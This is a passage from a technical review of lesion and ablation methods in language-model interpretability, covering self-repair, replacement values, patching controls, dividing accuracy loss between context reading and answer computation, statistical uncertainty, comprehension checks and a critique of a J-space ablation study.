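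If the score is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is only 1.02, the score changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

More recent work suggests that much of the rest isn't a reaction to damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Of 81 later components they tested, 52 opposed these neurons' signal even in the intact model, and 16 reinforced it. The opposition weakened in proportion to the signal, so what looks like repair may be a drop in opposition that was already there. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect here, but these experiments replaced the signal with its opposite, which need not shorten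 the residual stream as removing it does. They also cover only one task with a one-word answer.

Opposition of this kind seems to be common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they removed a layer's addition, the next layer could supply part of it instead of opposing it, mostly early in the network. This might also help explain why restoring a few layers among damaged ones can hurt, though nobody has tested that.

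Self-repair can distort the comparison between a targeted lesion and a random lesion of equal size. In the vision model that Kousar and Zia studied, compensation depended on what the missing block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. A targeted lesion may therefore trigger compensation that the random one does not, in which case the difference between their effects will understate how much the model used the lost content. Before reporting that a lesion had no effect, an experimenter can compare each later layer's direct effect with and without the lesion, as *The Hydra Effect* does, and then disable any layer whose direct effect grew.

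### The choice of replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two kinds of harm from replacing a component's activity. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts information that is wrong or conflicts with the rest of the model's state. In the eggs problem, a replacement taken from a prompt about 43 eggs would both delete the 48 and insert a 43.

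To reduce spoofing, the paper searches for the constant $a^{*}$ that does the least damage on average:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_{a}(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$. Because $a$ is the same for every prompt, fixing the component at $a$ removes all the information it carried about the prompt. Any extra damage from using zeros, means or resampled values instead must come from spoofing.

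The paper compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone, so the next word should be "John". The benchmark was a counterfactual replacement taken from the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Agreement with the counterfactual ranking of components |
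|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as substituting the optimal constant, so most of the importance measured by zeroing came from spoofing. The two methods also ranked the components quite differently.

The replacement can even make a helpful head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and found that, on text where the head had been helping, the correct token's score could rise entirely because of rescaling.

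Ahmad and colleagues explain such reversals by treating every replacement as a dose. If a neuron has the value $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its opposite, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, then replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the distinction between true and false, and −1 gives it the opposite statement's value. Take a neuron that is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Zeroing it on the true statement gives $\lambda = -3$, which pushes it well past its false value. Zeroing it on the false statement gives $\lambda = +3$, which triples the correct signal. Replacing it with the midpoint, 3, would give $\lambda = 0$ in both cases, which is the removal the experimenter intended. A dataset mean is close to the midpoint on average but can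 be far off for individual pairs, especially when $\Delta$ is small.

Finding the optimal constant requires a separate search for each component and task, and a constant fitted with a damaged context may not suit a clean one. A study that compares context-only and answer-only lesions should use the same rule for choosing replacements in all conditions and check whether the conclusion holds with a second rule.

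### When a random patch works as well as a clean one

A successful repair can also mislead. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, added a misleading riddle or wrongly solved examples to GSM8K problems and kept the problems that a model solved without the addition but got wrong with it. At one layer, Tai then replaced the vector used to produce the first word of the response. This puts a new state at the start of the answer while the cache still holds the misleading prompt. The replacement was the vector from a clean run of the same problem, random numbers with a matching spread, zeros, or a vector from another layer of the clean run.

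| Model and addition | Problems | Clean | Random | Zero | Other layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, riddle | 100 | 45% | 42% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, riddle | 100 | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B, wrong examples | 100 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong examples | 22 | 45% | 36–50% | 41% | 14% |

The figures are the share of problems that the model now solved. On the riddles, random numbers worked about as well as the clean source, so the results don't show that the patch restored lost reasoning. This is probably because the problem itself was still in the cache, so diverting the model from its wrong course was often enough for it to find the answer. The clean source had a clear advantage only for Llama3 with wrong examples, where it did 18 points better, and that result comes from a single random seed.

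For Qwen2.5 with the riddle, clean and random sources worked about as well as each other, but the result doesn't show that they worked equally well. The difference between them was −2 points, with an interval from −15 to +11. Tai's sufficient sample size for telling which side of a chosen threshold a difference falls on is $n \ge 2\Delta^{-2}\ln(2/\alpha)$, where $\Delta$ is now the distance from the threshold and $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. For a distance of 10 points and an error rate of 5%, that is 738 problems.

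A clean source can also work for a less specific reason than the one proposed. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) disabled attention heads that Qwen2.5-7B needs for adding and subtracting clock times. For the most important head, restoring its clean output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired 6%. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt, not the choice between adding and subtracting. When Quirke copied its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21 nats, but a control source that asked for the same operation as the target produced a rise of 1.34 nats.

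### Controls for a spliced cache

These controls separate most of the artefacts from real effects of the lesion.

| Control | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Splice in the cache of an identical clean run | The intact model's output, apart from rounding | A bug, such as misaligned positions |
| Give the intact model the cache of a different clean prompt with the same template and length | Fluent text that fits the other prompt | If accuracy stays high, the model doesn't need the replaced entries; if the text breaks down, splicing is itself disruptive |
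| Repair the damage with random vectors of matched size | Less recovery than with clean ones | If recovery is equal, disruption explains it and the clean content does not |
| Raise the lesion's strength from zero in small steps | A steady fall from the intact score | A sudden collapse or a reversal may come from a mismatch |
| Check the output for repetition, unfinished answers and loss on easy text | Wrong answers in normal prose | Broken text points to a failure of generation, not specifically of reading or reasoning |

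If the splice replaces only some of the cache, the second control will blend the two prompts. It then shows how much harm conflicting content does when no component is damaged.

The steps in lesion strength should stay within the range of values the model normally produces. Within that range, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line to three doses and used it to predict the response at two others, with a median error of 9% of the response's range. The response levelled off at doses beyond the model's normal range.

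If a partial splice fails these controls, the experimenter can leave the chosen tokens undamaged and let the model recompute everything after them. This repair recovered 49% in Qwen3. It tests something slightly different, because the undamaged tokens then read a damaged context. An answer-only lesion has no such substitute, because it requires damaged positions to read a clean cache. In that case, the best option is to weaken the lesion enough that the model still writes normal prose.

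## Comparing the four conditions and dividing the loss

The four conditions give the accuracy scores $A_{\text{intact}}$ (no damage), $A_{\text{ctx}}$ (context damaged), $A_{\text{ans}}$ (answer positions damaged) and $A_{\text{full}}$ (both damaged). Subtracting these scores from one another divides the loss between the two stages, but the result can mislead when the lesions interact or differ greatly in size.

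### The arithmetic

Each lesion causes a drop from the intact score:

$$d_{\text{ctx}} = A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{ctx}}, \qquad d_{\text{ans}} = A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{ans}}, \qquad d_{\text{full}} = A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{full}}$$

The interaction is whatever part of the joint drop the single drops fail to explain:

$$I = d_{\text{full}} - d_{\text{ctx}} - d_{\text{ans}} = A_{\text{ctx}} + A_{\text{ans}} - A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{full}}$$

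When $I$ is zero, each stage's share of the loss is simply its own drop. Otherwise the share depends on the order in which one adds the lesions. Damaging the context first costs $A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{ctx}}$, while damaging it after the answer positions costs $A_{\text{ans}} - A_{\text{full}}$. The usual compromise is to average the two orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value:

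$$\phi_{\text{ctx}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{ctx}}) + (A_{\text{ans}} - A_{\text{full}})\big] = d_{\text{ctx}} + \tfrac{I}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{ans}} = d_{\text{ans}} + \tfrac{I}{2}$$

The two shares always add up to the joint drop.

In an invented experiment, the intact model scores 80%, the context-only lesion 42%, the answer-only lesion 66% and the full lesion 30%. The single drops are 38 and 14 points and the joint drop is 50, so the interaction is −2. The order hardly matters, since damaging context reading lowers the score by 38 points if it comes first and 36 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives shares of 37 points for context reading and 13 for answer computation, so about three quarters of the loss can fairly be attributed to the damage to context reading.

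### When two small losses make a large one

Now suppose the scores are 80, 75, 74 and 30 (also invented). The joint drop is still 50, but the single drops are only 5 and 6, so the interaction is 39. The shares are 24.5 for the context and 25.5 for the answer. Damaging the context lowers the score by 5 points if it comes first and by 44 if it comes second, so its share of 24.5 is an average that is far from both values.

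An experiment with single-lesion scores of 55.5% and 54.5% would produce the same shares with no interaction. But starting from the full lesion, cleaning the context would raise accuracy from 30% to 54.5% in this additive case and to 74% in the other experiment.

Redundancy can produce the second pattern. If a model can work out an answer either while reading or at the answer position, it fails only when it loses both routes, so there is no correct way to divide the failure between the two lesions. An experimenter should therefore report all four scores and the interaction, and give shares only when the interaction is small. The two template tokens that compensate for each other in Qwen3 are an example, with an interaction of 6.53 points.

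A negative interaction means that the single drops add up to more than the joint drop. Some of this is unavoidable, because a question that either lesion alone would make the model miss is counted in both single drops but only once in the joint drop. A mismatch between clean and damaged states also produces a negative interaction. In the Gemma 4 result from Park and colleagues, accuracy was 64.3 points higher when both the context and the answer positions were damaged than when only the answer positions were, so the context's share would be negative unless the context-only lesion lowered accuracy by more than 64.3 points. Such a negative share means only that the damaged decoder worked better with a matching cache, not that the model reads better with damaged parts.

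### Four scores from a real model

Park and colleagues also ran all four conditions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table shows accuracy when they removed three quarters of the experts, along with the interaction and rounded shares calculated from their scores.

| Test | Intact | Context damaged | Answer damaged | Both damaged | Interaction | Context share | Answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
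| GSM8K | 96.2 | 91.5 | 86.7 | 74.2 | +7.8 | 9 | 13 |
| MATH-500 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 83.1 | +8.6 | 6 | 9 |
| HumanEval+ | 91.7 | 52.1 | 85.6 | 33.1 | +12.9 | 46 | 13 |
| MBPP+ | 96.9 | 63.4 | 84.4 | 52.4 | −1.5 | 33 | 12 |

Damage at the answer lowered scores somewhat more than damage to the context on the two mathematics tests, but far less on the two programming tests. The division of the loss is most trustworthy for MBPP+, where the two separate drops nearly add up to the joint drop. On MATH-500 the interaction makes up more than half of the joint drop, so the division into 6 and 9 is not very informative.

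Even a clean division of the loss shows only where the damage is, not why the model failed. On HumanEval+, the context lesion cut the median output from 2,300 tokens to 500. The model may have misread the programming problems, or it may have read them well enough and then stopped reasoning too soon.

Percentage shares become absurd when the joint drop is small. In one test on HumanEval+, the intact model scored 91.7. Removing half the experts gave 89.0 when they were removed only for reading the context, 92.9 when they were removed only for computing the answer, and 90.2 when they were removed for both. The joint drop of 1.5 points divides into 2.7 for the context and −1.2 for the answer, or 180% and −80%. Three of the four scores have published standard deviations, which range from 0.6 to 1.0 points over three runs, so these shares mostly reflect noise.

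### What counts as an equal dose

On the HotpotQA prompts that Wang and colleagues used, a context lesion would affect about 1,800 positions and an answer lesion only a few. If the context lesion does more harm, that may be only because it affects more positions. Whether to correct for this depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

**Equal strength per position** means applying the same lesion to the same layers at every chosen position. This is the right match for explaining the loss under an ordinary full lesion, because the two single lesions then combine into that lesion. It doesn't show that a context position is more sensitive than an answer position.

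**Equal total perturbation** asks whether a given amount of disturbance does more harm in one place than in the other. If a lesion changes the vector at position $i$ by $\delta_i$, one measure of the total is

$$D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2}$$

A lesion that moves each of 1,800 context vectors by a length $r$ has $D \approx 42r$. Matching that $D$ at a single answer position would take a change 42 times as long, which would probably push the model far outside its normal range. Shrinking the context lesion, or applying it to fewer positions, is safer.

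The total also leaves out the direction of the errors. Suppose attention averages evenly over $n$ positions whose values each carry an error of length $r$. Independent errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of about $r/\sqrt{n}$ in the average, while identical errors leave the full $r$. Fresh random noise at every position may therefore be too weak a control for a lesion that pushes every position the same way, even though the totals match.

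Matching the number of positions has a similar weakness, because the effect of a lesion depends heavily on which positions are chosen. Wang and colleagues found that lesioning Qwen3's last two prompt tokens lowered F1 more than ten times as much as lesioning the six tokens before them. A match by number should therefore average over many choices of context positions.

**Equal effect on a neutral measure** means adjusting the two lesions until they do the same harm to something unrelated to the task, such as predicting ordinary text. The comparison then tests whether the task depends on one stage more than ordinary text does. But the neutral measure may miss the damage that matters. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) had an updated version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash continue from caches that the previous version had made. They measured how far this shifted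 the model's next-token probabilities compared with using its own cache. As the cached text grew from 512 to about 32,000 tokens, the shift on web text stayed between 3.04 and 3.64 on their scale. On a task of looking up values in a list, it rose from 2.87 to 30.62, so two damaged caches could match on ordinary text and differ tenfold on retrieval.

After changing either dose, the experimenter has to rerun the joint condition with the new doses, and the shares then apply to the new lesion, not the original. Testing several doses also helps. In experiments by He and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K held up until the context lesion covered half the layers, then collapsed. When accuracy drops that steeply, the stage that looks more fragile at one dose may look like the less fragile one at the next.

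### Floors, ceilings and the choice of score

Accuracy has a floor at chance, which is 25% on a test with four options. If the intact model scores 80% and the single lesions lower its accuracy by 38 and 35 points, adding those losses predicts a score of 7% for the full lesion, but the model will still score about 25%. The resulting interaction of −18 points comes entirely from the floor.

Near the ceiling, the distortion is in the opposite direction. Suppose the log-probability of the right answer exceeds that of the best wrong answer by 3 nats, and each lesion removes 2. With either lesion alone, the right answer still leads by 1 nat, but with both it trails by 1. The effects are additive in log-probability, but in accuracy the entire loss appears as interaction. So the pattern of 80, 75, 74 and 30 could also come from two independent effects that reduce the same margin, rather than from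 two alternative routes to the answer. Tao and colleagues found that many correct answers survived the change of cache because the right token's margin was large enough, even though the model's internal states had changed substantially.

Recalculating the interaction from log-probabilities can separate these explanations. If the interaction disappears, the lesions probably act independently on the same margin. If it remains, redundancy becomes more likely, although mismatched states could also cause it.

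A few tokens or questions can dominate log-probability. When Wang and colleagues halved the number of experts at Qwen3's prompt tokens, 64% of the rise in loss fell on the first answer token. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they found that keeping all the experts at the first 32 prompt tokens removed 75% of the damage at the stop token, 28% at the first answer token, none at later answer tokens, and all of the damage to F1. Any of these figures could be reported as "the share of the damage due to the first 32 tokens". Averages and medians also differed. Sparing Qwen3's last eight tokens removed about half of the average rise in loss, but the median recovery was 83% among questions that the lesion had clearly affected.

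### How certain the division is

All four conditions should use the same questions, so that the analysis can compare the results for each question. Net accuracy does not show how many answers changed. In the study by Tao and colleagues, the updated model answered 49 of 192 questions correctly with its own cache of about 32,000 tokens and 60 with its predecessor's cache. That gain of 11 consists of 24 wrong answers that became correct and 13 correct answers that became wrong. McNemar's test uses only these 37 changes. If the caches were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 would occur about 10% of the time.

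Even that figure overstates the certainty, because it is calculated as if the questions were independent, when they came from only eight texts with 24 questions each. Tao and colleagues therefore resampled whole texts to compute their intervals.

For the interaction and the shares, a bootstrap is the simplest method:

1. Record the result of every question in all four conditions.
2. Draw questions at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keeping each question's four results together. If several questions share a text, draw texts instead.
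3. Calculate $I$ and both shares from this sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the values.

Interactions need many more questions than single drops do, because they combine the noise of four scores. If the four results were independent, the variance of $I$ would be

$$\mathrm{Var}(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} A_k(1 - A_k)$$

where $k$ runs over the four conditions. In the first invented example it would take about 8,000 questions to narrow the 95% interval to ±2 points, just enough to distinguish an interaction of −2 from zero. Using the same questions throughout usually reduces that number, but a study with 200 questions can detect only large interactions.

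A bootstrap over questions also measures only the variation that comes from the questions. Wang and colleagues ran a control that kept all the experts at randomly chosen document tokens. Two random choices of tokens gave results 1.8 points apart on the same prompts, a difference as large as the uncertainty from the questions. Measuring this additional variation requires several draws of each random lesion, and several runs when answers are sampled.

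Failing to detect a drop does not show that there isn't one. When Wang and colleagues halved Qwen3's experts in a run of 200 questions, they detected no change in F1, but the data were still compatible with a loss of four points. To show equivalence, an experimenter has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and check that the whole 90% interval lies within it. In a larger run, Wang and colleagues spared the instructions, worked examples, question and template, and F1 changed by +0.78, with a 90% interval from −0.31 to +1.89. With a margin of one point, this rules out a meaningful loss but does not establish equivalence, because a gain of more than a point is still possible. Experimenters should choose the margin before seeing the data, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose theirs afterwards.

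Testing many layers or tasks also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Lesioning only those spared tokens lowered the score by 1.86 points, with an interval that excluded zero, but the $p$-value was 0.07 after correction for six comparisons.

### Which stage is more fragile?

Two pruning papers disagree about whether prefill or decode is more sensitive to removing layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude in *PDTrim* that prefill is, while He and colleagues conclude from their work on Prefill-Only Pruning that decode is.

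Part of the conflict disappears once their measurements are expressed in terms of the four conditions. The gate scores of He and colleagues reflect a slight weakening of one stage in an otherwise intact model, so they roughly estimate $d_{\text{ctx}}$ and $d_{\text{ans}}$ for very small amounts of damage. Zhang and colleagues start with layers missing from both stages and measure the effect of restoring one to prefill, which corresponds to $A_{\text{ans}} - A_{\text{full}}$. In the invented example with redundancy, the loss from damaging the context is 5 points by one method and 44 by the other. Since *PDTrim* never removes a layer from prefill alone, its search cannot rank the stages.

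The ranking in *PDTrim* is based instead on a theoretical argument. Zhang and colleagues point out that damage during prefill affects every prompt token, and that each later step reads those tokens again, whereas damage during a single decode step affects only that step's token and the ones after it. That is true, but it compares a whole prompt with one generated token, and a long answer can contain thousands of damaged steps.

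The choice of layers probably matters too. To remove five of the 32 layers of LLaMA3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues deleted layers 24 to 26 and merged 22 with 23 and 27 with 28. This left at least the last three layers in place, and He and colleagues found that decode is most sensitive in the final layers. Damage to the context in late layers also has few routes to the answer, so testing late layers favours the conclusion that decode is the fragile stage. Testing early layers, which the context needs, could favour the opposite conclusion. Neither paper reports accuracy with those layers missing from decode alone.

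The best evidence concerns exposure, the share of a task's work that falls in each stage. In *Disaggregated Quantization*, Panferov, Kleinegger and colleagues (2026) held the damage constant and varied the task. They rounded a model's weights and activations to a 4-bit format in one stage at a time, after training the model to tolerate the rounding. On reasoning tests with long outputs, rounding during decode lowered accuracy two to four times as much as rounding during prefill in most models. On RULER, which has long prompts and short answers, prefill rounding lowered accuracy 1.1 to 4.1 times as much as decode rounding in seven of eight models. The error bars cover only variation within a training run, so a ratio of 1.1 means little, but the overall reversal is clear. It fits the two pruning papers, since Zhang and colleagues chose layers using short multiple-choice questions and He and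 colleagues scored whole written responses.

Exposure can't be the full explanation, however. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the mathematics prompts included four or five worked examples, while the programming prompts included none. The mathematics prompts probably had more context to damage, yet context damage hurt programming far more. A program may depend on more details of the prompt, or the shortened reasoning may explain the difference.

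The metric could explain some of the remaining difference. He et al. measured the loss on every token of a response, so a decode lesion that only changed the wording would count as damage even if it did not affect accuracy. The multiple-choice scores in *PDTrim* may instead understate decode damage, if prefill produced the first answer token.

An experiment could separate these explanations by running the four conditions on one model with each paper's list of layers, assigning the last prompt token to the answer side. Each list would need one test with long prompts and short answers and another with short prompts and long answers, both scored by accuracy and log-probability. Exposure is the main cause if which stage is more fragile depends on the test, regardless of which layers are missing, and the choice of layers is the main cause if it depends on the list.

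## Testing comprehension under the same lesion

The four conditions show at which positions a lesion does harm, but not what kind of processing failed there. After a context-only lesion, the model may have lost the words of the passage, or kept the words but lost what they implied. A comprehension check helps to tell these apart. It is a question about the same text, asked under the same lesion, that needs reading but little further inference. If the lesioned model fails the check, it probably lacked what it needed for the reasoning question too, whereas if it passes, it had at least the information the check required.

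### From copying a fact to holding every premise

Some comprehension checks are harder than others, so it is better to use several. Suppose the passage is "On Monday the shop had 48 eggs and the café had 36. On Tuesday the shop sold 30."

| Check | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | How many eggs did the shop have on Monday? | 48 |
| Paraphrase | What was the shop's stock at the start of the week? | 48 |
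| Linking two mentions | The business that made a sale on Tuesday began with how many eggs? | 48 |
| Other premise | How many eggs did the shop sell on Tuesday? | 30 |
| Reasoning question | How many eggs did the shop have left? | 18 |

The copying check repeats the passage's words, so a model can pass it by finding "shop" and "Monday" and copying the number nearby. The paraphrase removes most of that overlap. To answer the linking question, the model has to connect the shop that made the sale with the shop in the first sentence, and if it can no longer do so, it may well answer 36. Making that connection takes a small inference, so the reading checks are not sharply separated from the reasoning question. The useful result is the first row of the table that the lesioned model fails.

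The checks should cover every premise that the reasoning question needs. If a lesioned model retains each premise 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it retains all three premises of a three-premise problem only 73% of the time. Testing one premise per problem would therefore overestimate the share of problems the model had read in full by 17 percentage points.

Each check needs its own run, so that the model cannot use its answer to one check in the next. The question should come after the passage, so that every check uses the same damaged cache of the passage. If the question comes first, the model may read the passage differently for each check. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the question was what part of speech would come next, words such as "adjective" appeared in the model's activations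 at three positions in the passage. They did not appear when the question was only what word would come next, although the model still predicted an adjective.

### Making the check a fair match

After a lesion, a model may still pass a comprehension check only because the check is easier than the reasoning question. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong answer by 6 nats on the check and by 2 nats on the reasoning question. A lesion that cuts both leads by the same 3 nats would make the model fail the reasoning question but still pass the check.

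The remedy is to make the two kinds of question as alike as possible. In the table, every answer is a two-digit number, so a lesion that disturbs the form of the answer should affect all five questions. This kind of disturbance accounted for most of the F1 loss in one experiment by Wang and colleagues. The answers should also be the same length, since damage accumulates over generated tokens. If the intact model scores higher on the comprehension check, the experimenter can add distracting facts or lengthen the passage until the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question. The margins between right and wrong answers can still differ when accuracy is equal, so it helps to report log-probabilities as well.

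The check must also be impossible to answer without the passage, unlike many of the multiple-choice questions that Ok and Lee used. Invented names and random numbers help ensure this, and running the model without the passage shows whether it can still answer.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) comes close to a fully matched comparison, though in a small model built for the purpose. One module reads records of who holds each object, another reads records of where each person is, and the modules can exchange information only through a shared channel called a workspace. "Local" questions need one record, while "composition" questions such as "Where is the football?" require finding the holder and then the holder's location. The intact models answered 99% of local and 98% of composition questions correctly. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy on composition questions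 by 69 to 78 points and on local questions by at most 2.3. The models could still read each kind of record, so the loss came from a failure to combine them.

Some of that loss may be an artefact of zeroing the channel. A perfect guesser given only the question and the answering module's own records would have scored 46.5% to 52.9%, well above the 20% to 29% that remained. The result also doesn't show which module combined the information. The sending module might supply the holder's name for the receiver to look up, or it might already have worked out the location.

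He and Wu separated these possibilities by transplanting a message from one input into another. In the input that receives the message, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the input that supplies it, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. A receiver that ignores the message should answer "room", one that forwards a finished answer should answer "kitchen", and one that looks up Bill in its own records should answer "hospital". The main models gave the lookup answer in 97% of cases. Two other models, which differed only in their training data, had the same accuracy and ablation results, but one forwarded answers and the other looked them up. So when a lesioned model passes a reading check but fails a reasoning question, that result alone does not show where the reasoning happens.

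### The J-space ablation

The best-known recent lesion study with a broad set of tasks is *Verbalizable Representations*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It starts from a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. Adding activity along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. For layer $\ell$, the lens averages the effect of a small change at one position on the final layer at that position and all later ones:

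$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores gives one direction per token. At any position, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active, and they make up the J-space content there. This content accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

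At every token position, the ablation removes the residual stream's projection onto each of the ten most active J-lens directions across a band of layers. Its three strengths (light, medium and heavy) differ in how many layers the band covers. It spares any direction whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens in a clean run, to avoid blocking words the model was about to output. A control removes random directions over the medium band, so it covers fewer layers than the heavy ablation.

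The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the battery had fourteen tasks. The last column describes the usual form of the answer in each group.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none, even at the heavy strength | SQuAD, MMLU, odd-one-out, sentiment, grammatical acceptability | An option, a label or words from the prompt |
| Scores well below those of the intact smaller model Haiku 4.5 | Multi-hop reasoning, analogies, Caesar ciphers, TriviaQA, summarisation, translation, sonnets | Words that the model has to supply |
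| Smaller loss with written steps than without | GSM8K, answered both ways | A number |

Accuracy on the multi-hop questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, fell from near perfect to near zero under heavy ablation. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the ablated model still extracts facts from passages "roughly as well as before" but loses the ability to do tasks that need higher-order thinking. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues compare this selective loss to the division between conscious and automatic processing in people. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the original paper.

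Difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the pattern. Performance held up on MMLU, which tests specialist knowledge, but collapsed on multi-hop questions that the intact model answered easily. The form of the answer is a serious rival explanation. The model could choose or copy its answer in the tasks where performance held up, but had to supply one in most of those where it collapsed. MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but only the score on TriviaQA fell sharply, and there the model has to produce the answer unaided. Asking the TriviaQA questions with four options, and the MMLU questions without any, would show how much of the difference is due to format.

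The exemption for likely next tokens may also favour extraction. When the model is about to copy "Denver" from a passage, "Denver" is probably among its ten most likely tokens, so the ablation leaves that direction alone. But the ablation can still remove the direction for "spider", which the model needs in order to reach "8". The choice of direction can matter. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) removed single J-lens directions from a Qwen model, which kept 72% of its answers without the direction for the concept the prompt asked about, but only 53% without the direction for the answer itself. The exemption cannot be the whole explanation, since translation also consists of likely next tokens and still suffered.

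The reading and reasoning tests in this battery also use different texts. The SQuAD result shows that the ablated model can find an answer in a paragraph, but not that it understood the sentence about the animal that spins webs. A matched check would give the ablated model that sentence and ask what the animal spins.

GSM8K comes closest to this kind of check. The ablated model is tested on the same problems with and without written steps, and to write correct steps it must retrieve from the text the numbers and what they count. Where it solves a problem with steps but not without them, the failure can't be due to losing the text. The paper's explanation is that the model doesn't have to hold the steps internally once they are written down. Written steps might also repair an incomplete first reading, much as they narrowed the gap between Ok and Lee's two prompt orders.

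Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, compared two questions about the same sentences under a narrower version of the ablation. A "recall" question asked which of two people in the sentence matched a description of a profession. A "binding" question asked who did what to whom, for example who treated someone. With $M$ for the average margin of the right answer in log-odds, and a prime for the lesioned model, they calculated

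$$\Delta = \frac{M_{\text{binding}} - M'_{\text{binding}}}{M_{\text{binding}}} - \frac{M_{\text{recall}} - M'_{\text{recall}}}{M_{\text{recall}}}$$

If the margin fell from 4 to 2 on binding and from 5 to 4 on recall, $\Delta$ would be 50% minus 20%, or 30%. Dividing by each question's own clean margin corrects for one question being easier than the other, but the ratio becomes unstable when a clean margin is small.

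Removing the ten most active directions damaged binding specifically in Gemma-3-27B-IT, but not in Qwen3.6-27B or Gemma-3-12B. The control was removing a random subspace of the same size. The cause of the difference is unclear because Gemma-3-27B-IT is both larger than Gemma-3-12B and tuned to follow instructions. For the two unaffected models, the result suggests that the record of who did what lies mostly outside the J-space, which would help explain how a model can lose its J-space and still extract facts.

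### Changing a concept only at the question

In another experiment, *Verbalizable Representations* gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks on each of eight short passages, each in an identifiable language. It intervened only at the question tokens, swapping the J-lens coordinates of the passage's language with those of another, such as Spanish with French. After this swap, the model answered "French" when asked to name the language of a Spanish passage, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

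The continuation and the detection of the French sentence both test comprehension, and both show that the model still tracked the passage's language. The wrong answers also matched the swapped-in language, as they matched the swapped-in country when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced Italy with France.

If the passage comes first, the swap leaves the passage's cache undamaged, but the swap counts as damage to computing the answer only if the boundary comes before the question.

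The position of the swap also complicates the comparison between tasks. A model continuing a Spanish text can draw on the passage, which the swap did not touch, so the continuation might have survived because it hardly depends on the edited positions. A companion experiment with eleven passages avoids this problem by swapping at every position. Its tasks all depended on the length of the lines in a text. Changing the line length in the J-space from the forties to the sixties changed the model's answer when it was asked for the length, but not where it broke lines when continuing the text.

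An answer-only version of the fourteen-task battery would start the ablation at the last prompt token. An experiment in the paper's appendix comes close to this by removing the direction for a single intermediate concept. According to the text, the direction is removed only at the position where the lens reads the concept, but according to the figure caption, it is removed at all positions. The experiment measures the change in the model's predictions, not accuracy on a battery. Running the full version should be practical in open models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) that his team reproduced J-lens findings in Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens computed from only 25 short prompts.

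### What successful extraction leaves open

The ablated model may have failed at multi-hop questions because it did not form the necessary inferences while reading. Its success on SQuAD does not rule this out, because extraction needs the cache to hold the passage's words in a form the model can find and copy, but not anything the passage only implies.

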